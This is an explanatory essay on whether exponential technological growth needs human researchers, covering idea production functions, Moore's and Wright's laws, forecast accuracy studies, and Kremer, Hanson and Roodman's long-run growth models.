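# Does exponential technological growth depend on human researchers?

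## What is exponential technological growth, and why does it matter who does the research?

Exponential technological growth is improvement by a constant percentage each year. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Whole economies also grow this way, but more slowly. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports that income per person in the United States has risen by around 2% a year for 150 years. People did nearly all of the research behind both trends. AI systems have now begun to do some of it, so it has become a practical question whether the growth needs human researchers.

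### Growth patterns and doubling times

Suppose a technology starts at a level of 100 and reaches 200 after ten years. It could continue in several ways.

| Pattern | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Average yearly growth, decade by decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 7.2%, 4.1%, 2.9% |
| Exponential | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 7.2% throughout |
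| Accelerating | 100 | 200 | 800 | 6,400 | 7.2%, 14.9%, 23.1% |

The easiest way to tell these patterns apart is by doubling time, the number of years a technology takes to become twice as good. In the exponential series, it is always ten years. In the slower series, the technology gains 100 points every decade, so the first doubling takes ten years, the second twenty and the third forty. In the accelerating series, the doubling time falls to about five years in the second decade and a little over three in the third. All three series are identical for the first ten years, so a short run of data is not enough to tell which pattern a technology is following.

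A rule of thumb converts between the two ways of quoting growth: divide 70 by the yearly percentage to get the doubling time in years. Jones uses it to restate Moore's law as growth of 35% a year. (That is a continuously compounded rate, the usual convention in this literature. Someone who checked once a year would see a rise of about 41%.)

### What "the level of technology" means

The level of a single technology can be almost any measure of its performance, such as transistors per chip, calculations per dollar, or bushels of maize per acre. For AI software, economists often use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

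None of these units is the natural one. Tadepalli (2026) makes this point about AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and it holds generally. Scoring chips by the square of their transistor count, for example, would double the measured growth rate without any change in the chips. The growth would still be exponential, because the square of a quantity that grows by a constant percentage also grows by a constant percentage. A related difficulty is that nobody knows how to count ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) deal with this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by defining an idea as a proportional improvement, so a steady flow of ideas means steady exponential growth by definition. They concede that this is a convenience, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been the more accurate title.

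The usual proxy for the level of technology in a whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. TFP rises when a country produces more from the same workers and machines, but not when it produces more only because it has more of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output of the US private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6% in 2025 and combined inputs grew 1.7%, so TFP grew 0.8% (the figures are rounded).

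TFP is a rough proxy for technology. In FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, TFP grew 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022 and grew 1.6% in 2023. It fell in 2022 even though American firms had not lost technical knowledge. According to the notes to the series, TFP also reflects changes in efficiency, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses. Bloom and colleagues therefore use averages over whole decades, which smooth out the business cycle but not slower changes in these other factors.

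### How research turns into growth

In the simplest accounting, a technology's growth rate equals research effort multiplied by research productivity, which is the percentage improvement per unit of effort. If growth holds steady while effort rises, research productivity must be falling as fast as effort rises.

To explain why it might fall, economists use an idea production function, an equation that links the growth of a technology to the research going into it and to the level already reached:

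growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort (the effective quantity of research done in a year), and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale. Anything else that makes a given amount of research more or less fruitful, such as the institutions around it, has to be included in θ.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the growth rate changes as more researchers work at once. If λ were 1, doubling research effort would double the growth rate. If λ is below 1, some of the added effort is wasted, most obviously because researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.75, a hundredfold increase in research effort raises the growth rate only about 32-fold.

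β (beta) describes how much harder further improvement becomes as the technology advances. One common explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call it the "fishing out" effect. At β = 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth that the same research effort can deliver to less than a fifth of what it was. Since β depends on the yardstick for A (scoring chips by the square of the transistor count would halve it), a β for chips and a β for a national economy are not directly comparable.

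When does this equation produce exponential growth? Growth is exponential if the left-hand side stays constant. But A is rising, so the term A^(−β) is shrinking, and it shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. Only a rising R^λ can make up for that, and it rises at λ times the growth rate of R. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

where g_A and g_R are the yearly growth rates of technology and of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, written r: the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort in steady growth.

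MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort growing 4% a year, so technology grows by 0.75/2.4 × 4% = 1.25% a year. At these rates, research effort doubles about every 17 or 18 years and technology every 56, so each doubling of technology takes a little over three doublings of research effort. Their β is an estimate for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015 that assumes λ = 0.75. With λ set to 1, the same data gave a β of 3.1. The 4% is rounded from measured growth of 4.3%.

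If research effort in this example stops growing, with every researcher who leaves being replaced, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate halves to about 0.6% in 33 years and falls to 0.3% after a century. Technology is then at 1.8 times its starting level, compared with 3.5 times if research effort had kept growing. Growth is therefore slower than exponential even though the workforce never shrank. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

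A one-off increase in research effort does not change the long-run growth rate either. If research effort doubled overnight and then went back to growing 4% a year, technology growth would rise to 2.1% for a while, then fall back towards 1.25%. The level of technology would end up about 24% higher than without the doubling. The growth rate would stay higher only if research effort kept growing faster than 4% a year.

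### The same curve from different causes

In this equation, constant research effort produces constant exponential growth only if β is exactly zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a knife-edge. With outside inputs fixed, growth slows toward zero if β is even slightly above zero, and accelerates if β is below zero, because each advance then makes the next proportional advance easier.

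Technology can grow exponentially with a fixed number of researchers if ideas never get harder to find, or with a growing number of researchers if ideas do get harder to find. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the number of researchers changed, as well as how fast technology grew.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe a rival family of theories in which β is in effect zero, so a fixed population can sustain steady growth. A growing population doesn't speed it up because λ is in effect zero as well. One possible reason is that experiments must be done in sequence, so extra researchers mostly wait. Trammell and Korinek point out that historical data of the kind Bloom and colleagues use determine the ratio λ/β, but not whether both numbers are high or both are low.

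This hardly matters for forecasting the next few years of a trend. If λ = 0.075 and β = 0.24, each a tenth of the earlier values, the ratio is unchanged, and 4% growth in research effort still gives 1.25% growth in technology. But if research effort rises a hundredfold overnight, the growth rate jumps from 1.25% to almost 40% a year with the original values, and only to about 1.8% with the smaller ones. Both versions eventually raise technology to a little over four times the level it would otherwise have reached, but the first gets most of the way there within decades and the second takes centuries. Decades of smooth growth in the number of researchers are almost no help in choosing between the two versions, because that record contains nothing like a hundredfold jump.

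### Why it matters that the researchers were people

In most of this literature, research effort, R, comes from people. In Jones's model, people produce ideas, and since anyone can use an idea once it exists, more researchers mean a higher level of technology for everybody. Research effort can rise because a larger share of the population does research or because researchers are better trained, but both sources are limited. The share can't exceed the whole population, and Jones reads the evidence as showing that schooling makes researchers more productive by a certain amount, not by a constant percentage each generation forever. In the very long run, research effort can therefore keep growing only if the number of people grows. Populations grow exponentially when nothing checks them, because people reproduce in proportion to how many there already are. In Jones's model, then, technology grows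 exponentially in the long run because population does.

That input has changed slowly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the world has about 10 million researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Each additional researcher has also been a separate brain that works at roughly the same speed as the others and communicates with them only slowly. Any estimates of λ and β from historical data therefore apply to research done by people, in amounts that grew slowly.

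An artificial researcher, an AI system that does research work a person would otherwise do, could change both the amount of research effort and how effectively that effort produces progress. The number of artificial researchers would depend on the supply of computing hardware and the efficiency of the software, rather than on births and doctorates. Research effort might then be partly a product of the technology it improves. λ and β might also be higher or lower for systems that share information faster than people do or that all tend to try the same things. The historical record comes from human researchers, whose brains work at a roughly fixed speed and whose number has grown slowly, so measuring it more precisely will not by itself show what happens when that input changes.

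There are three broad possibilities. Growth might continue at its old rate, with doubling times about the same, if artificial researchers supply the increases in effort that people used to supply. It might accelerate, because artificial researchers can be manufactured and their number can grow far faster than a human population. Or it might slow, if people contributed something besides hours of research that artificial researchers don't.

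## Have technologies really improved exponentially?

Many technologies have improved by a roughly constant percentage a year, in records that mostly cover ten to forty years. The rates range from about 1% to more than 60%. A few important technologies, such as coal mining and nuclear power, have shown no lasting fall in cost. The records also don't show what drives the improvement, because trends based on time and on the amount produced fit them almost equally well.

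### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who then ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He had only a handful of data points, but he extended the trend for ten years to forecast about 65,000 components in 1975. That year he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

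Chips kept to the revised pace for decades. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists microprocessor transistor counts that grew 36.3% a year from 1972 to 2006, doubling every 1.9 years. The growth rate for memory chips, in a series that begins in 1959, was 43.2% a year, a doubling every 1.6 years. (Both rates are continuously compounded, as before.)

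Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that smaller transistors were also faster, used less power and made computation cheaper, so people came to use "Moore's law" for all of these trends. Since the mid-2000s, the trends have no longer moved together. Clock speeds stopped rising quickly, and each new manufacturing process now increases transistor density by less than earlier ones did. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in late 2025 and advertises a density gain of about 15% over its previous process, whereas Moore's law would need a gain of 100% every two years.

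Chip designers have made up much of the difference by using more silicon. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 AI processor, has 80 billion transistors. Its 2024 successor, Blackwell, has 208 billion, but Nvidia had to join two pieces of silicon to fit them in. In those two years, the transistor count rose by 160% per processor, more than the doubling that Moore's law predicts, but by only 30% per piece of silicon.

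### Improvement outside computing

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) analyzed cost and production records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They found that computing improved unusually fast, but that the other technologies followed roughly the same exponential pattern. The paper quotes and disputes Bill Gates's claim that exponential improvement "is rare" and that the computer industry had given people the wrong idea about it.

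Christopher Magee and his colleagues at MIT reached a similar result with measures of performance, such as the energy that a kilogram of battery can store. These are ten of the 30 technologies that Triulzi and Magee list:

| Technology | Measure | Years covered | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 65.1% | 1.1 | 0.93 |
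| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 1959–2007 | 43.2% | 1.6 | 0.98 |
| Microprocessors | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 36.3% | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 29.3% | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1926–1975 | 12.2% | 5.7 | 0.98 |
| Solar modules | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 9.5% | 7.3 | 0.94 |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7.0% | 9.9 | 0.95 |
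| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 5.7% | 12 | 0.82 |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 3.1% | 22 | 0.84 |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1996–2015 | 1.2% | 58 | 0.80 |

The median of all 30 rates is about 15% a year, less than half the rate for microprocessors.

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) propose a model of why so many unrelated technologies improve exponentially, and at such different rates. In their model, inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones. A larger stock of ideas offers more combinations, so the stock grows roughly in proportion to its size, as long as science keeps supplying new basic ideas. Technologies improve at different rates because some can absorb new ideas more easily than others. In an engine, a change to one component usually disturbs several others,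 and engineers have to deal with side effects such as waste heat. Chip designers can change one part more independently of the rest.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in the data that such a line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) reports R² values above 0.7 for all 28 technologies in the study.

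This is weaker evidence than it looks. A straight line on a logarithmic scale also fits the two non-exponential series in the previous section's table of growth patterns, with R² values of 0.96 and 0.95. A high R² means that a technology improved a lot and fairly steadily, but not that its growth rate was constant rather than gradually falling or rising. Triulzi and Magee also fit their lines only to record-setting data points, which removes any temporary setbacks.

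### How well the trends predict

A harder test is to take the data available at some past date, extend the trend, and compare the forecast with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond did this for 53 technologies. They made more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on six years of cost data and reaching up to 20 years ahead.

They treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

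Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ (mu) is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock. In a random walk, if a shortage of materials raises the cost by 20%, the next forecast starts from the higher cost and falls at the old rate. The more traditional method assumes that costs return to a fixed trend line after a shock.

Forecast errors grow with the horizon for two reasons. New shocks pile up each year, and any mistake in estimating μ counts again each year. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error (on the logarithmic scale) is

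K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate of μ. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from the error in μ. With m = 5, as in most of Farmer and Lafond's tests, the two terms are equal five years ahead. Twenty years ahead, the error in μ contributes four times as much as the shocks do.

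The actual errors were larger than this formula predicts, because cost changes in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction. Once Farmer and Lafond corrected for this, errors grew with the horizon about as the model predicted. Forecasts also became more accurate when they used more years of history. This is some of the best evidence that improvement rates are stable, because older data would have made forecasts worse if the rates had been changing quickly. However, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, which is evidence against stable rates, although few of the series are long enough to test this.

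Even when costs fall at a stable average rate, forecasts can be far off. Farmer and Lafond estimated from 33 yearly changes that the cost of solar modules had fallen about 10% a year, with typical yearly shocks of 15%. Their figures imply that the price would fall from $0.82 per watt in 2013 to about $0.15 in 2030, but that such a forecast would typically be off by a factor of 2.1 after ten years and 3.2 after twenty. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

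Fast-improving technologies were also less predictable. On average, a technology that improved 10% a year had yearly shocks of about 10%, while one that improved 50% a year had shocks of about 40%.

### Does time or production drive the improvement?

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Economists call this pattern the experience curve, or Wright's law. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which a factory's staff get better at building aircraft as they build more of them.

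Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, and four other formulas. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between the formulas were small. Accuracy depended about ten times as much on how predictable the technology was as on which formula was used.

The two laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose the cost of a product falls 20% with every doubling of cumulative output. If cumulative output doubles every three years, the cost falls 20% every three years, or about 7.2% a year. The same data then fit both Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative output.

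The laws give different predictions only if production growth changes. The last two columns of this table show what Wright's law predicts if it changes after year 9.

| Year | Cumulative output, steady growth | Cost, steady growth | Cost if yearly production stops growing | Cost if cumulative output doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
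| 6 | 4,000 | $64 | $64 | $64 |
| 9 | 8,000 | $51 | $51 | $51 |
| 12 | 16,000 | $41 | $43 | $33 |
| 15 | 32,000 | $33 | $39 | $21 |
| 18 | 64,000 | $26 | $36 | $13 |

Moore's law predicts a cost of $26 in year 18 in all three cases. Under Wright's law, the cost could be anywhere from $13 to $36, depending on what people do.

In general, when cumulative output grows at a steady rate,

yearly rate of cost decline = ω × growth rate of cumulative output

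where ω (omega) measures how strongly cost responds to experience. It is 0.32 for a 20% fall per doubling. Nagy and colleagues measured all three quantities separately for their 62 technologies and found that the equation held closely. They concede that their data can't separate the two laws, because the database lacks enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached the same conclusion with 51 products. Wright's law can forecast much better than Moore's only if the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a great deal, and in most of their data it follows a smooth exponential.

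Even a perfect experience curve doesn't prove that experience lowers costs, because lower costs also raise production. Suppose that research alone cuts the cost of a product by 10% a year, and that customers buy 2% more for each 1% fall in price. Sales then grow 20% a year, and cumulative output soon grows at the same rate. Costs will fall by 29% with each doubling of cumulative output, even though production experience did nothing to lower them.

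To separate the effects of time and effort, Magee and colleagues counted the patents in each of their 28 technologies as a measure of inventive effort. In nine of them, performance had little relation to patent output (R² below 0.5) but still rose roughly exponentially with time. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, take this as a sign that Moore's law does not depend on effort. If they were right, ideas in those fields would not be getting harder to find (β would be close to zero).

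Patent counts are too incomplete a measure of effort to support that reading. Engineers borrow heavily from other fields, so a field's own patents leave out much of the work behind its progress. Laser research, for example, helped optical telecommunications whether or not the resulting patents were classified under telecommunications. Almost any smoothly rising series also fits an exponential trend well, so a good fit with time is not strong evidence that time matters more than effort.

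The Second World War offers a better test, because governments ordered weapons whether or not they had become cheaper. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study of military production, led by François Lafond, which found that growing experience and a separate trend over time contributed roughly equally to falling costs. This suggests that both laws are partly right, at least for goods whose production rose very quickly.

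The laws may also apply at different scales. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the MIT work, suggests that experience curves suit a single design made in one factory, while Moore's law better describes long-run change across many designs. Experience in a factory can make an existing product cheaper to produce, but replacing that product with a better one usually takes research, which can happen before anyone has made much of the new product.

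The steady trend described by Moore's law most likely reflects steady growth in something people were doing, such as production or research, even though the law, taken literally, implies that the number of researchers doesn't affect the pace of progress. The number of people doing research on chips did rise a great deal while the law held, but the cost records don't show whether research, production or some other activity mattered most.

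### Technologies missing from the record

The datasets are biased towards technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data, which would exclude products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their improvement was not statistically significant. Some of those 13 may still have improved. Brazilian ethanol became about 5% cheaper a year, but its cost varied so much that the fall might have been due to chance. Others, such as crude oil and petrol, had no clear downward trend.

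The best-known exceptions are in energy. Farmer and Lafond found that coal, adjusted for inflation, cost about the same as it had in 1890, although its price had varied by a factor of three or so in between. The cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants roughly doubled or tripled. Solar modules, by contrast, came into use at about the same time as nuclear power and became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013.

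The 53 remaining technologies are also less varied than they might seem. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of the chemical series stop in the early 1970s because they come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. They therefore leave out the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the raw material for many of these products.

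Leaving out failed technologies affects the average rate of improvement more than it affects the shape of the curves. The data support the claim that technologies which improve for decades tend to do so at a fairly steady percentage rate, but not the claim that every new technology will improve exponentially.

Singh and colleagues tried to use patents to estimate improvement rates for technologies that lacked measured ones. They sorted 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 technologies and scored each technology by how central its patents are in the citation network. They then used the 30 technologies with measured rates to work out how the score relates to improvement. The approach builds on *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015), which found a correlation of 0.76 between another patent measure and improvement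 rates.

The estimated improvement rates for the 1,757 technologies average 19% a year. Nearly 83% of the rates are below 25%, and only 201 technologies are estimated to improve faster than integrated circuits. Candles, at 2.8% a year, are among the slowest, and the 20 fastest all involve software.

These figures are useful for a rough ranking, but they can't show whether improvement is exponential, because the method assumes that it is and estimates a single rate for each technology. The individual rates can also be far off. When Triulzi and Magee applied a closely related version of the method to the 30 measured technologies, it estimated that electronic computation improved 102% a year, compared with a measured 33%, and genome sequencing 12%, compared with a measured 29%.

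The software estimates are the least reliable. None of the 30 measured technologies is software, and the fastest of them improved 65% a year. The estimate for network management software is 228.8% a year. In the exponential equation that Singh and colleagues use, that rate means a nearly tenfold improvement every year, or about nine billionfold in a decade.

### Choosing a measure

Some of the measures in these datasets combine several qualities. Triulzi and Magee's measure for 3D printing, which improved 37.6% a year, multiplies printing speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add up, so gains of only 7.5% a year in each of the five would produce that figure. The 7% for batteries is for energy per kilogram alone, so the difference between the two rates is due more to the measures than to the technologies.

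Changes in quality also make progress hard to measure. Television sets became much better over the decades, but a simple price series doesn't show that. Making power stations cleaner and safer raised their costs, which looks like a lack of progress if the only measure is dollars per kilowatt-hour.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the period. Triulzi and Magee's genome sequencing series, from 1970 to 2004, has a doubling time of 2.4 years. In Farmer and Lafond's separate 13-year series, the cost of DNA sequencing halved about every ten months. Anyone relying on the longer series would have badly underestimated how fast sequencing improved during the shorter one.

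### S-curves

Single designs often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. A whole field can still improve exponentially if better designs keep arriving. Suppose each new design eventually performs ten times as well as the last, and a new one takes over every decade. The best available performance then grows by an average of about 26% a year, even though every design eventually stalls. If one replacement arrives ten years late, progress nearly stops in the meantime.

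Singh and colleagues argue that S-curves disappear in long-run data on whole fields. They cite Clayton Christensen, who found that individual components in his data levelled off only at particular firms, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that an apparent levelling-off did not last in optical photolithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto chips.

Other long records do contain plateaus. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 11 data series with 18 plateaus and 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average. The group picked these series as examples of progress stopping and identified the plateaus by eye, so the series can't show how common plateaus are, only that a trend can run for decades and then stop for years.

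Whether a record contains a plateau also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries of a technology. Triulzi and Magee treat incandescent bulbs and LEDs as separate technologies because they rely on different science. Light per dollar from incandescent bulbs increased 4.5% a year from 1883 to 1990, and light per lamp from LEDs increased 36.2% a year from 1972 to 2009. The measures differ, so the two records can't simply be joined, but a single history of electric lighting would probably show growth speeding up when LEDs took over.

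Something similar seems to have happened in computing. Nagy et al. and Farmer and Lafond both cite studies that found information technology improved at an accelerating rate over long periods. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

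## Did growth speed up as the number of people rose?

Growth has accelerated over periods far longer than the technology records cover. World population probably took many thousands of years to double before farming, but at the growth rate of the 1960s it would have doubled in 34 years. The best-known explanation is that more people had more ideas, and better technology then fed more people. This feedback broke down as richer societies began to have fewer children, and growth in the leading economies has since been roughly steady.

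### Kremer's argument

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with two assumptions. The first concerns ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everybody can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

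growth rate of A = g × P

where P is population and g is research productivity per person. This is the idea production function with the whole population as potential researchers, λ = 1 and β = 0.

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, more children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back near subsistence. The theory implies that better technology eventually made populations larger but not significantly richer (Ashraf and Galor, 2011, *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*).

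How many extra people an improvement can support depends on land. Suppose that

output = A × P^(1−s) × land^s

where s is land's share of production. Land is fixed, so each additional person adds less than the one before. Income per person stays constant only if population rises in proportion to A^(1/s). Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of s, and at that value a doubling of technology supports eight times as many people.

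Population therefore grows 1/s times as fast as technology, and technology grows in proportion to population. Together these give

growth rate of P = (g/s) × P

When the human population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. Animal populations instead grow exponentially while food is plentiful and more slowly as it runs short.

Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. With other values of λ and β, the growth rate of population is proportional to P^(λ − sβ), so growth accelerates whenever λ exceeds sβ. For example, if λ = 1, β = 1 and s = 1/3, doubling the population still raises its growth rate by almost 60%.

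In this argument, the population that matters is everyone whose ideas can reach a place, given enough time. It therefore doesn't imply that more populous countries should be richer. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented all over the world.

### Population growth over a million years

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population that go back to one million BC. These are some of them, with the growth rate from each date to the next one in his series:

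| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 230,000 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 500 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 1,200 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 |

Population grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. Population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates across 37 periods, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight. When he estimated the exponent on population instead of assuming it was 1, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4. Three other sets of population estimates showed the same pattern.

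Kremer considered whether technology could have sped up its own growth regardless of the number of people. To match the population record, each doubling of technology would then have to raise its growth rate about eightfold (β = −3). Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anything like that much. The feedback might have been that strong in the past and weakened recently, but Kremer thought it more plausible that research needs people.

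### Regions that lost contact

Many other things changed along with population, so Kremer also compared places that had lost contact with each other. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. If the regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster. This is how they stood in about 1500:

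| Region | Land (million km²) | Population | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |
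| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | Inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the separation |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. Kremer calculated that the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds overstate the evidence, because they are correct only if nothing else relevant varies with land area. A larger landmass tends to have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors were irrelevant. The model also fits the actual densities poorly. It reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if the effect of population is more than six times as strong as the one Kremer found in the world data. Even then, it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate. He suggested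 that the starting populations or the quality of land might explain the poor fit, but conceded that the model might be too simple.

Archaeological evidence shows that people in Tasmania once made bone tools and later lost the ability. A population may need to be large enough to preserve what it knows, as well as to discover new things.

### Separate eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a few long eras of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He fitted two versions to estimates of world output over two million years. One adds the eras together, and the other, which he preferred, lets one era blend gradually into the next.

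| Era | Doubling time, eras added | Doubling time, eras blended |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions had an average error below 2%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve. However, each version has eight adjustable numbers and the single curve has three, so their closer fit is unsurprising.

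In the blended version, the world was only about halfway into the industrial era in 2020, and growth should eventually approach 11% a year. Growth has shown no sign of rising toward that rate yet. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than the 15 years that Hanson considered the current doubling time.

Hanson also projected that if a new era outpaced the industrial era by a factor similar to those in past transitions, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. That forecast relies on only three transitions, one of which was from the evolution of larger animal brains to the spread of human hunters.

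Population size could still matter in this account. Hanson suggested that a new way of growing might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy has more chances to discover one. More people would then make the next way of growing arrive sooner, without speeding up growth before it does.

### Roodman's explosion date

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to continuous acceleration but added chance events such as plagues and wars. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much the future might differ from the present. Informally, his model is

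growth rate of Y = c × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is world output, c sets the scale, and δ (delta) covers steady losses or gains from other causes. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Using output estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, as he reports in the technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

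At B = 0.55, ignoring δ and the shocks, each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the one before. If the last doubling took 19 years, the next ones would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings would fit into 41 years, so output would become infinite in about 2060. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Its date is earlier because growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts for an economy of this size.

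Roodman didn't expect output to become infinite, and he had a precedent for doubting such projections. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

His model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69, but that assumes the model is correct, and his own checks cast doubt on it. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of its simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of forecasts from earlier data, while all four values since 1990 were low relative to such forecasts. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a sharper break than one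 would expect from smooth acceleration with random shocks, and the acceleration has recently faltered.

Roodman took the infinity as a sign of instability. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed. He thought the economy could become much larger, most plausibly through AI, but that a disaster was also possible.

### How much is guesswork?

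Most of the early figures are guesses. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's population estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

The output figures are no better, because they are mostly derived from the population figures. DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population series to estimate world output, and Hanson took DeLong's estimates for everything after 10,000 BC. Roodman's starting value, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. The three analyses therefore don't independently confirm each other.

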